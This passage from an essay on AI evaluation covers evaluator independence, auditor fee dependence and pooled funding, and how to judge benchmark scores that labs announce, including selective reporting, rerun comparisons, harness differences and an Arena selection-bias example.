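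Qualified opinions are harder to apply, because an evaluator has to decide whether missing evidence is important. The evaluator could count evidence as important if it could change the conclusion about whether the model crosses a threshold in the lab's own safety policy. That would make the decision less subjective, but it would also give labs a reason to write vague thresholds.

A listed US company must have an auditor, so if it dismisses one it has to hire another, and both events appear in public filings. A lab has no such legal duty to use an evaluator, so it can drop one without hiring a replacement. Any reporting duty should therefore start when the evaluator's work ends, whether or not the lab hires another. A lab might still avoid the duty by never inviting an evaluator.

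Brundage and colleagues suggest using government purchasing to encourage audits, with stronger requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the US regulator that inspects accounting firms, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Private auditors would conduct most audits, and governments would set and enforce minimum standards.

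### What fees do to independence

Financial auditors have settled standards and a legal mandate, but they still depend on their clients for income. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, just over half of it for services other than the audit. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the description doesn't fit the firm as a whole. But Enron was the biggest client of Andersen's Houston office, whose partners depended on it far more than the firm did.

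EU law requires rating agencies to publicly name any borrower that provides more than 5% of their annual revenue. Analysts can't take part in negotiations over fees, and their pay can't depend on how much revenue the agency earns from the borrowers it rates. A lead analyst can work on the same borrower for no more than four years.

Arena could adopt the 5% rule without changing how it earns money, and readers would then know which labs it depends on. The Enron case shows that a company-wide percentage isn't enough. Arena should also keep the staff who run the ranking out of sales negotiations with labs, and disclose how much revenue comes from private tests.

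A more ambitious reform is to stop labs from choosing their evaluators and paying them directly. Labs would pay into a common pool, and an independent body would assign the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator earns a quarter of its revenue from each of four labs. It would lose that quarter if a harsh report drove one of them away. A pool would prevent that lab from taking its fee elsewhere.

The best evidence for such a system comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of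 their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment combined all these changes, so it doesn't show how much the pool contributed. A second team could also measure the same chimney and show that the first had been wrong, an advantage that AI tests often lack.

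A pool wouldn't give evaluators access to unreleased models. Even METR, which Anthropic didn't pay, needed the company's permission to see its models and records. A lab unhappy with a report could offer less access next time, so the pool's rules would have to require labs to give the assigned evaluator the agreed access and require the evaluator to report any refusal. If labs controlled the total budget, they could also weaken critical evaluators by cutting it, so an outside body should set the contributions.

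## How to judge a score that a lab announces

Until evaluators or regulators adopt rules like these, most people will learn a model's scores from the lab's own launch announcement. The lab chooses which tests to report, how to run them and which rivals to include. An outsider can still learn a good deal from what the lab reports and leaves out.

### Which results labs choose to show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 labs released in 2025. The labs reported at least one benchmark for 112 of the models, and 231 different benchmarks in all. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one lab's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

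The most popular benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics contest, and it appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. If labs chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time.

Selective reporting can make a model appear better than an equally good rival. Suppose a lab runs 40 tests comparing two equally good models, and each comparison has a chance error of 3 points. If the lab shows only its model's 12 best results against the rival, its model will appear to lead by more than 3 points on average.

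The same pattern would appear if labs honestly chose tests to suit each model's purpose. Some of the 139 models generate images, video or sound, so a maths contest wouldn't help buyers judge them. More than a quarter of the 231 benchmarks dated from 2025, so labs that released models early that year couldn't have used them all. Baack and colleagues recorded only the tests that labs showed, not the tests they ran but left out, so their counts can't separate the two explanations. They also excluded model cards, the technical documents in which labs often report further tests.

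Two of their other findings are clearer signs of marketing. Labs tested their models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. Labs also changed their descriptions of what a test measures. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it described it as a programming test.

A lab can have a good reason to drop a test. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, after finding serious flaws in it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's explanation of that decision, describes how often labs changed their methods while still using the test. Anthropic averaged its score over 5 attempts for one model, 25 for the next and then 5 again. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored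 from 67% to 71% on the full set.

### Do outsiders get the same scores?

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with scores from its own reruns. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight labs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's rerun | Gap in points | Standard error of the rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
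| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI compared scores for eight labs' models with reruns and concluded that labs rarely overstate their scores systematically. Seven of the labs had published scores, which were on average 1.1 points above the reruns. Mistral hadn't published one, so Epoch AI used a score from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. No gap was statistically significant.

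The comparison was lenient, however, because a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test, so random variation in a model's answers would cause an error of less than one point. The larger errors in the table must therefore come mostly from the small number of questions. But the labs used the same questions, so that source of error should largely cancel out in a comparison of two scores.

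Epoch AI also found a much larger gap on the same test. Anthropic announced 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, and Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it couldn't identify them because labs often don't publish their prompts.

SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader comparison, is less reassuring. It matched 194 lab-reported scores with outside scores for the same models and tests. The labs' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), but I would not rely on that figure.

 

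SPAR Research's *How We Built This* lists a typical gap of 0.2 points, which doesn't fit an average of 5.0, and reports that an audit found 27 problems with the project's method. Some of the matched scores also came from different settings.

There is usually no second score to compare with the lab's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results, and 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. These differences don't show who was wrong, since the settings often differed and the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

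Agreement on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that labs don't usually invent or grossly inflate their figures on a test that anyone can repeat. It doesn't show whether a model saw the questions in training, because that would raise both scores. It also doesn't show that a lab was equally careful elsewhere. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has an unremarkable gap in the table, although Meta's Arena score came from a different version of the model.

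Scores on GPQA Diamond are unusually easy to reproduce because the model only has to choose among four answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared different prompts and settings for one model and found scores from 74% to 80%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But on SWE-bench Verified, where the model works as an agent with tools, changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

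### One model with two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a results table that lists 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings.

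ARC Prize, the test's maker, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes the standard harness as provider-neutral and the adapter as specific to OpenAI.

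Both scores are genuine. OpenAI says its settings better reflect real use and don't target this test, and the run with the adapter also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. The 99.9% is relevant to developers who use those settings. But the footnote mentions only Astra, which implies that the other figures in the row came from the standard harness. If so, the 99.9% isn't comparable with them. With the standard harness, Astra's lead over Opus 5 shrinks from 70 points to 32. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already reported how much the same kind of change helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

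Astra wins either way, but in other cases the order can change. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that four labs published within about a week and found that they mixed the labs' own runs with figures from rivals and public rankings. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, while Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reported 49.6% for Meta's model. A reader comparing the two scores would conclude that Meta's model was better.

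Opus 5 appears in both tables, which allows a rough comparison of the two labs' models. OpenAI gave Opus 5 26.9% and Meta gave it 50.3%, so the labs can't have run the test in the same way. Astra beat Opus 5 by 14.5 points in OpenAI's table, while Meta's model fell 0.7 points short of it in Meta's. Astra therefore probably did better than Meta's model, but the size of its lead is unclear.

### Six questions to ask, in order

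1. Who ran the test? Look in the footnotes or a separate document on methods. In Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation*, for example, the company says that it took rivals' scores from their makers unless it noted otherwise. In Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the company says it generally gave each rival the better of its published score and Meta's own rerun, which is generous but still mixes settings. If the lab doesn't say who ran a test, assume that it did so itself, with settings that suit its model. For comparisons, prefer a ranking that treats every model alike. The public ranking for DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, uses one harness and runs the full set four times, according to Epoch AI.

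2. Which version did they test? The announcement should give the exact model name, effort setting, harness and any fallback model. Meta's best results for Muse Spark 1.3 came from a "max reasoning" setting that it was holding back for more safety tests, so customers couldn't use it, as TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reported. OpenAI's figures for Astra are the highest at any effort setting, so one table may combine several settings. If the lab doesn't identify the version, treat the score as a sign of what it can build and wait for a retest through the public service before buying.

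3. How many variants did the lab try? Arena doesn't publish this number, so at present only the lab can supply it. A "preliminary" mark shows that the lab tested the model privately, but not how many others it tested. If you can't find a number, don't assume it was one. Ten is a reasonable guess for a large lab, since the 2025 audit attributed 10 variants to Google and 27 to Meta. With 1,000 votes each, luck could then add up to about 17 points, so treat a smaller lead as a tie. For a fixed test, find out how many runs the lab made and whether it published the average or the best.

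4. Does the score rest on data collected after the lab made its choice? On Arena, compare the release date with the number of votes, and check whether the score still includes votes from the private test. For a fixed test, check whether the questions are newer than the model or hidden from the lab. OpenAI did this for Astra because the model might have seen old software flaws in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version built from flaws reported between June and August 2026. The new version may simply be harder, so memory needn't explain the whole drop. If you can't date the data, assume that it played a part in the choice and that the score is somewhat too high.

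5. Which usual tests are missing? Compare the announcement with the lab's previous one and with what rivals published in the same month. Lists from 2025 are already out of date, because leading models now score above 90% on tests such as GPQA Diamond. A lab that shows its defeats deserves more trust. OpenAI's table for Astra includes Humanity's Last Exam with tools, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. If a lab drops a test that its rivals still report and gives no reason, its model probably didn't lead there, though it may not have done badly. Safety tests need a separate search. Baack and colleagues found none in the 2025 announcements, and four of the six alignment tests in OpenAI's table for Astra are its own internal ones.

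6. Who could have stopped publication? For the lab's own tests, the answer is always the lab. For outside tests, read the evaluator's policy or, in a safety report, its statement about redactions and the lab's right of approval. If neither exists, assume that the lab could have blocked the result. A good score then says little about how many bad ones there were, and the absence of an alarming safety report is not evidence that a model is safe.

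### An example: 1,480 against 1,470

A lab announces an Arena score of 1,480 for its new model and says that the model was the best of 10 variants, each with 1,000 votes. A rival's model scored 1,470 from a single entry, also with 1,000 votes, so the announced lead is 10 points.

Each score has a chance error of 11 points. Suppose that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10. The formula for selection bias then gives about 12.5 points of luck in the winning score. The best estimate of the model's true score is therefore 1,467.5, slightly below the rival's. The next table shows how this result changes with the number of variants, assuming that all the errors follow a bell curve.

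| Variants tested | Expected luck in the 1,480 | Best estimate of the true score | Chance that the model is better than its rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1,480 | 74% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1,475.4 | 64% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 1,467.5 | 43% |

With 10 variants, it is unclear which model is better, though the rival is slightly more likely to be. With two, the lab's model is probably better, but there is about a one in three chance that it isn't. These results also depend on the assumed spread of the variants' true scores. If the 10 variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, luck would add about 8 points to the lab's score on average, and its model would keep a lead of 2. Readers could estimate the spread themselves if the lab published all 10 scores.

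Readers don't need that estimate if Arena scores the released model only on votes cast after its release. The new score will probably be near 1,467, and the lead will disappear. If 1,000 new votes give 1,480 again, readers don't have to discount the 10-point lead for the number of variants. The lead still has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the order remains uncertain. With 10,000 new votes for each model, the margin falls to just under 10 points, and a reader could reasonably say that the lab's model is ahead.

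If Arena pools the old and new votes instead, about 6 of the 12.5 points that came from luck will remain after the first 1,000 new votes. A buyer who has to decide in launch week should treat the result as a tie and choose by price or by testing the models on their own work. Even with a real lead of 10 points, users would prefer the model's answer only 51.4% of the time.
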